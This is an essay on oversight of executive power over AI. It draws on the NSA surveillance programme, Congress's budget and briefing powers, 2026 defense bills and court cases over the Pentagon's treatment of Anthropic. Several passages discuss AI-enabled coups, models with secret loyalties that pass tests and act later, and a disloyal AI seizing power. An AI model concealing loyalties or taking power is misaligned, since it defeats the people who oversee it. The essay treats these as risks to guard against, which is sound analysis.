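A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early opinions that declared the programme legal, without his supervisor's knowledge. Yoo argued that Congress could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He left out a section of the 1978 law that allows surveillance without a warrant for only 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant to limit the president in wartime. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been approving the programme under a false impression of what it did.

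The president renewed the order about every 45 days, but these renewals may not have been much of a check. Each rested on an assessment of the terrorist threat. The CIA drafted these assessments until May 2003, when a new centre for analysing terrorist threats took over. The analysts who wrote the first ones did not know what they were for, and the CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph, supplied by the White House, recommending the surveillance. If a draft did not make a strong enough case, a CIA lawyer could ask the analysts for more. Staff who prepared the later assessments came to call them the "scary memos".

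### The companies' cooperation

The NSA needed help from telephone and internet companies because they owned the cables. The first letters to the companies said the president had authorised the request and the attorney general agreed it was legal, according to passages quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), a post on a national security blog. Three companies gave the NSA access to the content of e-mails, one of them from October 2001 until January 2007. Gonzales told investigators that the attorney general's signature mattered partly because it reassured the companies.

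A company that received such a letter could not judge the legal argument, since even the NSA's general counsel was not allowed to read the opinion. It could refuse, however. USA Today reported in 2006 that the telephone company Qwest had declined to hand over its customers' call records, and the programme continued without it. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had helped.

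An AI lab could be in the same position if an official brought it a classified order and a one-page assurance. The lab could ask whether its cleared lawyers may read the legal opinion and which inspector general knows about the order. If the official refuses to answer either question, the lab has a reason to hesitate.

### The revolt of March 2004

After Yoo left in May 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith read his opinions and found that they did not cover everything the NSA was doing. They persuaded the new deputy attorney general, James Comey, and then Ashcroft. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on March 4, 2004, a week before the order expired. Comey became acting attorney general and refused to approve parts of the programme. Cheney warned him that he was risking thousands of lives.

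On March 10, White House officials briefed eight congressional leaders and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue, but three of the Democrats who attended disputed this. That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the order to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that Comey was the attorney general now. Bush renewed the programme the next morning, and Gonzales signed the order in place of the attorney general, who had signed every earlier one.

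The Justice Department's lawyers had by then run out of legal means. Goldsmith advised Comey that the president's decision bound the whole executive branch, and Comey did not order the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to stop cooperating. But Comey and Goldsmith had drafted resignation letters, and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, had written one that would also withdraw the bureau from the programme. Mueller and Comey each spoke to Bush privately on March 12. Comey said Bush seemed not to have known how serious the objections were. Five days later Bush agreed to change or end the activities that the department considered unlawful. The prospect of losing so many senior officials in an election year probably mattered more than the legal argument, which the White House had already rejected.

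The revolt came 29 months into the programme and stopped only part of it. The NSA ended its bulk collection of internet metadata on March 26, 2004, but the government immediately looked for another legal basis, as emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013) recounts. The surveillance court supplied one on July 14, so the gap lasted less than four months. The New York Times had a story about the programme in October 2004 but held it at officials' urging until December 2005. The last presidential order expired in February 2007, and a 2008 law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than it had under the part of the programme Bush had acknowledged.

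Parts of the inspectors' full report became public only in April 2015, when the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General announced their release after a lawsuit by The New York Times. The programme was at most a partial capture, because an elected president had approved it and the NSA's inspector general found no evidence that anyone had deliberately misused it. Still, it suggests that officials who bypass the normal checks can sometimes expect Congress or a court to approve much of what they did.

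### What AI may change

Both operations depended on people who could refuse, resign or talk. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88 percent. If AI does most of the work and only three people are needed, the chance falls to 27 percent. One person who refuses may not stop the order, but might warn somebody who can.

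*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The paper's central point is that a leader who could replace enough of them with AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer need their support.

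The people who build AI systems could also give them secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would behave normally in tests and act on the loyalty only when it mattered, so a military buyer might install it without knowing. The loyalty might pass to the model's successors if developers used the model to help build them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reported that insiders at leading labs said AI was writing as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, so fewer people there would notice if someone had tampered with it.

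Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about exclusive access. If only one faction could use the strongest model, it would have the equivalent of a huge, skilled and discreet staff for hacking, planning, persuasion and designing weapons. North had to recruit a general, pilots and bankers, any of whom could have exposed him, whereas an official with sole use of a model might need only a few technicians.

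A single national project could make this gap much larger. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a comparable model. She notes that people dispute whether the Act could do this in practice. If this worked, inspectors, courts and rival agencies would have to check the project using weaker AI than its staff had.

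Slow oversight may be the most serious problem. It took about two years to expose North's operation and 29 months to change the surveillance programme. A faction with a six-month lead over other AI developers would have to act within that time, and oversight that slow would come far too late.

### Objections to the coup scenarios

Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. In a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a disloyal AI to take power for itself, because he could hardly use people to control the AI while using the AI to overpower people. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but it would do little to protect everyone else from an overconfident one, whose failed plot could leave the AI in charge.

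AI also cannot yet replace most of the people a government depends on. Soldiers guard buildings, technicians maintain data centres, and other workers supply the electricity. A faction that controlled every AI model in Washington could still fail if an army brigade ignored it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a coup could succeed in the near future, but a weaker reason to doubt a slower capture, in which officials use AI to spy on opponents, win arguments inside the government and remove people who object. Both reasons will also weaken as robots and autonomous weapons improve.

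Labs can train models to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, which would restore some of the refusals that automation removes. A model that refuses reliably could protect the state better than thousands of frightened employees, but all its copies share the same training, so whoever changes that training can remove the refusal from all of them at once. A model may also not be able to tell an illegal order from a legal one if whoever gives the order controls what the model knows. Philbin and Goldsmith saw the legal problem in 2003 only because they could compare the legal opinions with what the NSA was doing.

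The faction's exclusive lead may be short or never exist. While several labs compete, other agencies can buy AI nearly as good as the faction's, which is a good reason to take the scenario less seriously today than under a single project. Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about what AI will be able to do. The claim that AI will reduce the number of people whose refusal matters seems well supported. It is much less certain that a small group could then take over a whole country.

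### Why overseers need their own sources

Harris and Harris want a national project to have safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. That is an odd model, since the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Having several overseers is more promising, but their number matters less than whether each gets information independently of the others.

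Suppose five overseers each have a 30 percent chance of noticing an abuse. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so at least one notices it about 83 percent of the time. If all five rely on one briefing and draw the same conclusion from it, they notice it only 30 percent of the time, as one overseer would. Two independent overseers notice it 51 percent of the time, more often than five who share a briefing.

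The overseers may still differ in how closely they listen. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the briefing leaves out the abuse, in which case none of them can notice it. When the briefing includes it, each overseer has a 60 percent chance of noticing, so each one's overall chance is again 30 percent. The chance that at least one of five overseers notices is then 49 percent. Adding a hundred more could not raise this above 50 percent, because the faction controls what goes into the briefing.

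The surveillance programme shows the danger. NSA directors and other staff gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, 17 of them before the press revealed the programme. Hayden said nobody in those briefings suggested stopping it. The members depended on what he and the White House told them, and few could bring a lawyer or an engineer. The first effective challenge came from people who could examine the legal opinions and the NSA's activities for themselves.

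An AI project could repeat this mistake even with a well-designed set of watchdogs. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, an internal audit team and a separate risk team. All three would then rely on the technical teams for their information. She also proposes that a representative speak for dissenting staff to keep them anonymous, which would add another source. So would inspectors who can run their own tests on the model and read its usage records without asking the project's leaders.

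Independent overseers must also be able to act. Mueller's objection carried weight because the programme needed the FBI to follow up its leads. An inspector who notices an abuse but can report it only to the official responsible for it adds very little protection.

### Whether rivalry exposes a faction or provokes one

People who want to divide power over an AI project often argue that rivals will expose a faction that tries to seize it. Others reply that rivalry gives every faction a reason to seize control before another does. Both can be true, and an example shows when each is likely to matter more. In it, two factions must each decide whether to hold back or seize the project. This table gives the value of each outcome to the first faction.

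| | The rival holds back | The rival seizes control |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Seize control | 5 | 2 |

The first faction would rather share control than seize it, but its worst outcome is to hold back while the rival seizes control. If the rival will seize control with probability p, holding back is worth 6(1 − p) and seizing control is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p. Holding back is better only if p is below one third. A faction that would prefer to share control might therefore seize it out of fear that the rival will.

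Now suppose the rivals can see enough of each other's work that an attempt to seize control would probably be discovered and fail. Seizing control from a rival who holds back is then worth, say, 3 instead of 5, and holding back is better as long as p is below 60 percent. The arrangement is therefore stable even when the factions trust each other less. But if AI made a quick seizure permanent and raised its value to 7, seizing control would be the better choice however much a faction trusted its rival.

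The two histories give some support to the claim that rivalry exposes factions. The Justice Department changed the surveillance programme because it had access to the facts and the White House valued its signature. Shultz and Weinberger lacked the full facts about North's operation and were apparently unwilling to go to Congress. The arms sales became public only through a rivalry inside Iran's government. Rivals are therefore useful only if they can see the work, have something the faction needs and are willing to use it.

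Neither history shows officials seizing control because they feared another office would do so first. Cheney's staff and North worried about communists, terrorists and interference from Congress. Fear of a rival office is more plausible when a project might give whoever controls it a permanent advantage, but the argument for this is still theoretical. Forethought recommends working on safeguards that would help whether there is one project or several.

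The most dangerous arrangement is probably several agencies hiding powerful models from each other. Each would have reason to suspect the others and little chance of catching them. An agency that wants its rivals to hold back should therefore let them inspect its work, even though they may use what they learn against it.

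## Judging whether Congress can overrule the executive and the lab

Agencies that inspect each other's AI models all answer to the president, who can tell them to stop. Congress doesn't answer to the president, and it can cut off a programme's money, change the law or question the lab's chief executive in public. But to overrule the executive, enough members must know what the project is doing and then agree on a measure that the president will sign or cannot avoid.

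### What Congress can see

Most committees can question officials and lab executives in open hearings, but officials will not discuss classified work there. Oversight of secret intelligence work falls mainly to two select committees, one in each chamber. *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight* (Gibson, 2017) explains that other committees are involved too. As much as 80 percent of the intelligence budget goes to the Defense Department, so the armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees also oversee intelligence work. The judiciary committees become involved when someone alleges an invasion of privacy.

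Which members of Congress hear about an AI project depends on which agency runs it. The intelligence and defense committees would expect briefings on a project run by the NSA, while a largely different group would expect them on one run by the Energy Department. The executive usually chooses the agency, and it can further limit who is briefed.

| Route | Who in Congress learns | When the executive can use it |
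|---|---|---|
| Open hearing | Everyone | The work is unclassified |
| Intelligence briefing | The two intelligence committees | The work is an intelligence activity |
| Limited notice | Eight leaders | Covert action, in extraordinary circumstances |
| Special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees | Defense work that needs more than ordinary secrecy |
| Waived special access programme | The chair and senior minority member of each of those panels | The defense secretary decides that a fuller report would harm national security |

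The eight leaders are the top Democrat and top Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The president must tell the other committee members that a limited notice exists and describe it in general terms. After 180 days he must give them access or explain again why he will not.

The law allows limited notice to Congress only for covert action, which means influencing events abroad while hiding the US role. Training an AI model is not covert action, though using one to sabotage a foreign data centre might be. The White House has not always kept to this limit. The NSA's surveillance after 2001 was intelligence collection, yet for years the White House briefed only a few congressional leaders about it. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003 saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate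 the programme without consulting staff. The letter changed nothing at the time, though the sealed copy he kept later protected his reputation.

The Pentagon must send the defense committees an annual report on its special access programmes and notify them at least 30 days before starting a new programme. A waiver limits the audience to about a dozen people. They can object, but they would find it hard to win a vote on a programme they cannot describe to their colleagues.

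Members' one drastic remedy is to reveal secret information in Congress, where the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A member who did this today could still lose a committee seat and the trust of colleagues, so it is likely only in an extreme case.

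### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and the War Department hid the money in its budget under vague headings such as "Expediting Production". Aschenbrenner's claim that Congress did not know about the project is nearly right. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb. Officials told four senators that June. These seven legislators then helped pass the funding without a debate about its purpose.

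Senator Harry Truman came closest to finding out for himself. The committee he chaired investigated waste in war spending, and its staff had asked about an enormous plant near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was preparing to make plutonium. When Stimson telephoned him on June 17, 1943, and said the plant was part of an important secret development, Truman replied, "you won't have to say another word to me."

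Truman evidently learned something anyway, because a month later he wrote to a former Senate colleague that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. In March 1944 he asked to send an investigator, and Stimson refused. Truman got a full account only on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

Truman's committee had subpoena power and a good reason to investigate, but it could not check Stimson's assurance without risking exposure of the project. Truman was probably right to accept the assurance in the middle of a war, though a dishonest secretary could have given the same one.

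Spending on the Manhattan Project eventually forced the War Department to tell more people about it. In early 1945, Representative Albert Engel, who sat on the House Appropriations Committee, threatened to question the project's cost on the House floor. Officials persuaded him to wait, and in May they took him and four colleagues to see the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The department gave appropriators access it had refused investigators because it would need the appropriators' votes again.

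A secret AI project would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project in some ways. A lab has investors, private customers and staff who move to its rivals, and a large data centre needs land and a lot of electricity. Truman's investigators noticed the plutonium plant because of its size. Their successors would notice a data centre for the same reason, but they would not know what its owners were training the model to do.

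### The range of policies that no new law can change

Even if most members of Congress know about a policy and dislike it, changing it by law requires the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. The gridlock interval is the range of policies that no new law can change, because at least one of the three would object to any change.

A scale from 0 to 100 can represent how much autonomy the military may give its AI systems, where 0 allows none and 100 lets them choose and attack targets without supervision. In this example, the House wants a policy of 40, the Senate 55 and the president 80, and each prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its own. The example ignores Congress's power to override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

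| Policy the executive has set | Who blocks a change | Policy after Congress responds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The House blocks an increase; the Senate and president block a cut | 50 |
| 80 | The president blocks a cut; both chambers block an increase | 80 |
| 85 | Nobody blocks a cut to about 75 | About 75 |
| 95 | Nobody blocks a cut to about 65 | About 65 |

Any policy from 40 to 80 survives, but a policy of 95 does not. The president prefers 80, so he would sign a bill that sets the policy less than 15 points from that. Both chambers want the lowest number he will accept, so they send him a bill at just over 65.

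Suppose the defense secretary wants 95. If he orders 95, he ends up with 65, and if he orders 85, he gets 75. His best choice is to order 80, which no bill can overturn. Congress may therefore restrain the Pentagon without passing anything, so a year without new laws is poor evidence that it had no influence. The restraint is weak, however, because it holds the Pentagon only to what the president wants.

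McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, drew from this the lesson that Congress has to put controls into the first law, since it cannot count on correcting an agency afterwards. Suppose Congress and the president agree on a law that they all understand to mean 55. If the Pentagon later interprets it to mean 80, the two chambers cannot restore the original bargain over a veto. The first law can require consultation, deadlines and public reasons, which slow the agency down and alert the people it might harm. For an AI project, an expiry date would be especially valuable because it would force the president to come back for another vote.

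*Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (Ferejohn and Shipan, 1990) examined a similar sequence in which the agency acts first, and added a committee that decides whether a bill reaches the full chamber. If the committee's ideal policy is 90, it would rather keep a policy of 95 than let the full chamber cut it to 65, so it holds back the bill and the secretary can safely go beyond 80. A committee at 70 would prefer the cut and release the bill. In this example, the committee protects the Pentagon only if it wants more autonomy than the president does.

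The same scale can include a lab's own limit. Suppose a lab will not let its model go beyond 30. All three bodies want more than that, so they could agree on a law that forces the lab to allow, say, 45. If the lab's limit were already 45, the House would block any law raising it. A lab that is content with the present law needs only one of the three bodies on its side to keep it. The Pentagon could still get what it wants through a contract or from another lab.

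The Pentagon's decision to stop at 80 also depends on Congress being able to see the policy. If the Pentagon can keep a policy of 95 secret, nobody will write the bill that cuts it to 65.

### Why annual funding changes the bargain

In the example so far, the existing policy continues if Congress does nothing. Funding is different, because most defense spending stops unless Congress votes for more. Suppose the military could use no autonomous systems without new funding, which would put the policy at 0.

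The president now has to compare each funding bill with 0 instead of 80. If Congress funds the programme on condition that autonomy stays at 50, a veto leaves him 80 points from what he wants and signing leaves him 30 points away, so he should sign. The two chambers could settle on something between 40 and 55, far below the 80 that was safe before.

The president has some leverage, because the House does not want the policy at 0 either. It would accept anything below 80 if the only alternative were nothing. If the president could convince the House that he would veto anything below 75, he might get 75. The outcome depends on which side can better endure a lapse in funding and which side the public would blame.

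Three practices weaken this power. The most common is the stopgap funding law, which keeps an existing programme at 80 and brings back the gridlock interval. In fiscal year 2025, the US military operated under a full-year stopgap for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress has more power over an AI project that has not begun, since a stopgap rarely pays for new programmes.

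Congress also votes on defense money in very large bills. The 2027 bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion, and a $200 million AI contract is about 0.02 percent of that. Few members would hold up soldiers' pay over it. They can instead add a clause barring the department from spending any of the money on a particular use, but the clause has to survive negotiations over everything else in the bill.

The executive can also ask for money that does not need an annual vote. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the administration requested nearly $69 billion of the bill's funding as one-time mandatory spending. The committee put it in the annual bill instead, saying that steady funding works better than one-time infusions. The change would also let Congress reconsider that spending next year.

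### Letters and bills in 2026

The model predicts that a complaint will fail if the president is happy with the policy and no deadline forces him to bargain. The letters about CAISI fit this prediction. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, protested against the pause in CAISI's public reports, which had still not resumed in November. In August, Tucker reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", as the White House was declining to publish its testing framework. A letter may still be worth sending, because it puts an objection on record and may bring a reply that a committee can use later, but an official can ignore it without penalty.

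In October, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill on the security of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the defense secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, whether anyone has stolen or sabotaged a model, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would report a theft of weights or similar incident within 72 hours, and a serious flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

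The bill would mainly strengthen the Pentagon's control over the labs. It would give the executive more information about its suppliers, which few presidents would veto, so the gridlock interval is not the main obstacle. Congress would gain much less unless its committees also received the reports. How the $100 million threshold is measured could also matter a good deal. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies worth "up to" $200 million each, and the rules would need to make clear whether that ceiling counts or only the money spent.

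The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, which sets defense policy each year, has more ambitious AI provisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and it could not let AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

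Much of this text came from a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The committee's Republican majority accepted the Democrats' text, which might look like Congress overruling a president who wanted fewer limits.

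The bill seems milder on closer reading. Its central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the review process it would write into law were both already in a Pentagon directive. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, although surveillance was half of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also found important gaps in Congress's proposals to protect civilians.

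This is roughly what the model predicts, since the parts that survived were close to what the executive already accepted. They would still have some value as law, because a defense secretary can withdraw a directive in a day but needs both chambers to repeal a statute. The testing requirement is more doubtful, because the administration has proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would do the testing.

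Congress also attached smaller penalties. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's version restricts some officials' travel until they meet objectives set in the bill. This is a minor penalty, but it affects the official personally and does not endanger any operation, so it is a more believable threat than cutting off the whole department.

Gridlock also protects policies that the president dislikes. Trump wanted the previous year's defense bill to override state AI laws, but the compromise text left out the override after strong resistance from both parties, MeriTalk reported. The Senate had already refused to put one in a tax and spending law. A lab hoping to escape state regulation could not get a new federal law just by persuading the White House.

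### The defense bill in December 2026

None of the Senate's AI provisions for fiscal 2027 is law as of December 5, 2026. ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) reports that the defense bill stalled in July. Democrats were in the minority, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so a group of 41 senators can also block a bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not got past committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

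A bill this likely to pass attracts other proposals. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to use it to exempt AI from antitrust law. This is another reason to read the final text closely, since a lab may gain more from one clause than it loses from a chapter on autonomous weapons.

The annual spending bill is late as well. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15, six weeks into the year it is supposed to fund. The current stopgap funding runs out on December 11. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards a single package combining another stopgap, the defense authorization bill and a farm bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown,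 Fund Military*, report that he thought the text could be ready within days.

The negotiations show how strong Congress's power over money is, but also that members prefer to use it on Iran rather than AI. Thune and other Senate Republicans were reportedly warming to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying for other Pentagon needs, such as replacing munitions. It was still unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would agree. If they did, the deadline would have limited a president's war, which months of protest had not done. The AI provisions were in the same package but received much less attention, and negotiators who needed one more concession could easily give them up.

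### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they won at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. They take control on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, so Banks and Gillibrand would have to reintroduce theirs.

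Suppose the election is a landslide that moves the House from 40 to 25 on the autonomy scale and the Senate from 55 to 40, while the president stays at 80. The gridlock interval widens from 40–80 to 25–80, but on this measure the landslide does not change how far the executive can go. The Pentagon can still go to 80 without prompting a new law, and Congress would still cut a policy of 95 to about 65.

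Funding is different. The House would once have accepted any policy below 80 to avoid a lapse, but now that it prefers 25, it would rather let the programme end than pay for a policy above 50. The president can therefore no longer get 75 by refusing to sign anything lower, and the two chambers would now aim for a policy between 25 and 40.

Several of Congress's other powers do not need the president's consent at all.

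| Power | What it needs | Position from January 3, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | A committee's chair or majority | Democrats decide in both chambers |
| Reject a nominee | A Senate majority | Democrats can do it alone |
| Refuse to fund a programme | Either chamber | Democrats can do it, if they accept the wider effects |
| Pass a law | Both chambers, usually 60 senators, and the president | About six Republican senators and Trump must agree |
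| Override a veto | 290 House members and 67 senators, if all vote | Democrats are about 35 and 13 short |

Hearings may bring the earliest change. On December 3, before the new majority arrived, senators from both parties harshly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about national security risks, and several called for further investigation. A Democratic chair could question an AI lab's chief executive the same way, or demand the testing framework. Democratic leaders were already among the eight who receive limited notices, so the election adds little to what they are allowed to know. The party mainly gains control over whom committees summon and hire. Gibson cites an account of the Senate Intelligence Committee in which the chair effectively controlled all staff appointments.

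The Senate's power to confirm a defense secretary could matter soon. Trump has asked allies who might replace Hegseth, according to a Washington Post report that Rosenberg and Rainey list. A nominee who reached the Senate in January would need Democratic votes, and senators could ask for commitments about AI contracts and Anthropic before voting. But the president could leave an acting secretary in charge for months, and a nominee's promise is hard to enforce after the vote.

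Republicans will also lose a way to fund defense without Democratic votes. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defense request to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*, Thune doubted that he had the votes even among Republicans. From January they will not have the majorities to try, so a new national AI project would need funding from a Congress that the president's party does not control.

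### Whether overlapping committees weaken Congress

Gibson argues that adding overseers makes oversight of intelligence agencies worse, because each overseer leaves work to the others and the agencies seek out the friendliest one. Clinton, Lewis and Selin's survey of federal executives supports the general claim. It found that the White House had more influence relative to Congress when more committees oversaw an agency. If both are right, creating new committees on AI could weaken Congress's control over the Pentagon and the labs.

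Some of Gibson's evidence points to a different problem, disagreement inside a single committee, which merging that committee with others would not have removed. He describes the CIA's detention programme, which the White House, Congress, Justice Department lawyers and inspectors were all supposed to oversee. A 2014 Senate Intelligence Committee report concluded that the CIA had avoided their oversight and misled Justice Department lawyers, but the committee's Republicans published a rebuttal that called the report's methods flawed. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, the committee's chair and another Democrat on it offered competing reforms.

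Gibson also starts from scandals, which cannot show how many abuses the same overseers prevented. Before 1976, a few small subcommittees handled most oversight of the CIA, and their members often preferred not to ask questions. Congress created the present intelligence committees because investigators had found widespread abuses that those subcommittees missed or tolerated.

Extra committees can also help Congress bypass one that favors the Pentagon. In Ferejohn and Shipan's model, a committee that likes the Pentagon's policy can keep a bill from reaching the full chamber. A second committee with jurisdiction over the same lab may be able to send the chamber its own bill, and an appropriations subcommittee can add a spending clause without waiting for either. Similarly, Engel got to see Oak Ridge after Truman's committee had accepted a refusal.

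Overlap among committees is therefore more useful for finding out what a project is doing than for directing it. If several committees each demand a different change from a lab, the lab can choose among them and the White House can ignore them all. The objection to overlap is strongest once the facts are known and Congress needs to agree on a single bargaining position. Congress once gave most of its authority over a new technology to a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and that committee's record is a better test of Gibson's argument than a list of scandals.

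## Judging what the courts can stop, and how fast

A single federal judge can block a president's order within days, while Congress needs majorities in both chambers to overrule a president. But unlike a committee chair, a judge cannot open an investigation. The court must wait for somebody to bring a case, and the law limits who may sue and which decisions they may challenge.

### What a court needs before it can act

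Whoever sues must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Anthropic easily met this requirement in 2026 because it was losing business as a result of orders that a judge could cancel. A citizen who only believes that the Pentagon is using AI illegally lacks standing, because every other citizen could make the same complaint.

Secrecy makes standing harder to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications, fearing it would catch their own calls to clients and sources abroad. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had no standing, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was certainly about to. Only the government knew whom it was monitoring, and it did not have to tell the plaintiffs.

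The decision must also be one that courts can review, which under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for suing federal agencies, usually means a final decision with legal consequences. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco had to decide whether Defense Secretary Hegseth's social media post, which barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, was such a decision. Government lawyers said he could not have meant it literally, because he had no power to issue so broad an order. Lin answered that this argument would let officials escape review of an order precisely because it was unlawful.

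She was stricter with the agencies that followed President Trump's ban, ruling that Treasury, State and several others had broken the Act by ending their use of Claude. Commerce, NASA and three others had begun to comply, but they won on that claim because the record did not show that they had finished deciding. All five still lost on Anthropic's constitutional claims. An office that calls its measures temporary may therefore be somewhat harder to sue.

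Finally, the court needs evidence, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians killed when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

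A contractor can lose its defence in the same way. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and demanded about $1.35 billion back from the two companies building it. They replied that the government had caused the delays by failing to share what it knew about stealth technology. Courts could not examine that argument without exposing secrets, so in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court refused to enforce either side's claim. The companies kept the money they had received but could not collect the rest of what they claimed. A lab with a classified contract could likewise be unable to prove that the Pentagon caused a project's failure.

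None of this stopped Anthropic, because the government publicly filed its whole record of the decision. A lawsuit over what the NSA had done with the company's Mythos model would probably have been much harder to bring.

### Deference and the steel seizure

Judges usually give extra weight to the executive's judgment on national security, a practice called deference. They do so because officials have intelligence reports and experience that judges lack, and because a judge who wrongly blocks a security measure may put lives at risk. Deference is strongest for predictions, such as whether a supplier might fail in wartime. It is weaker on questions of what a law means, which the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to decide for themselves.

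The best-known limit on presidential power comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential power into three categories based on what Congress has done, and courts still use them.

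| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | A priority order for computing time under the Defense Production Act |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain | Punishing a lab that declines to submit a model for testing |
| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | Weakest | Paying for an AI project that Congress has barred |

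A government takeover of an AI lab would resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The lab would argue that the takeover falls in Justice Jackson's last category, actions against the will of Congress, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. The president's lawyers would say that Congress has been silent about AI labs. The lab probably has the better argument, because the Court in *Youngstown* gave weight to Congress's earlier refusal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes.

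*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She held that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, and that breaking a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution. In *Youngstown*, Truman had taken over private property, while Trump was telling his own agencies what not to buy. *Youngstown* therefore protects a lab better against a government takeover than against an order to stop buying its products.

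### Why Judge Lin struck down one designation

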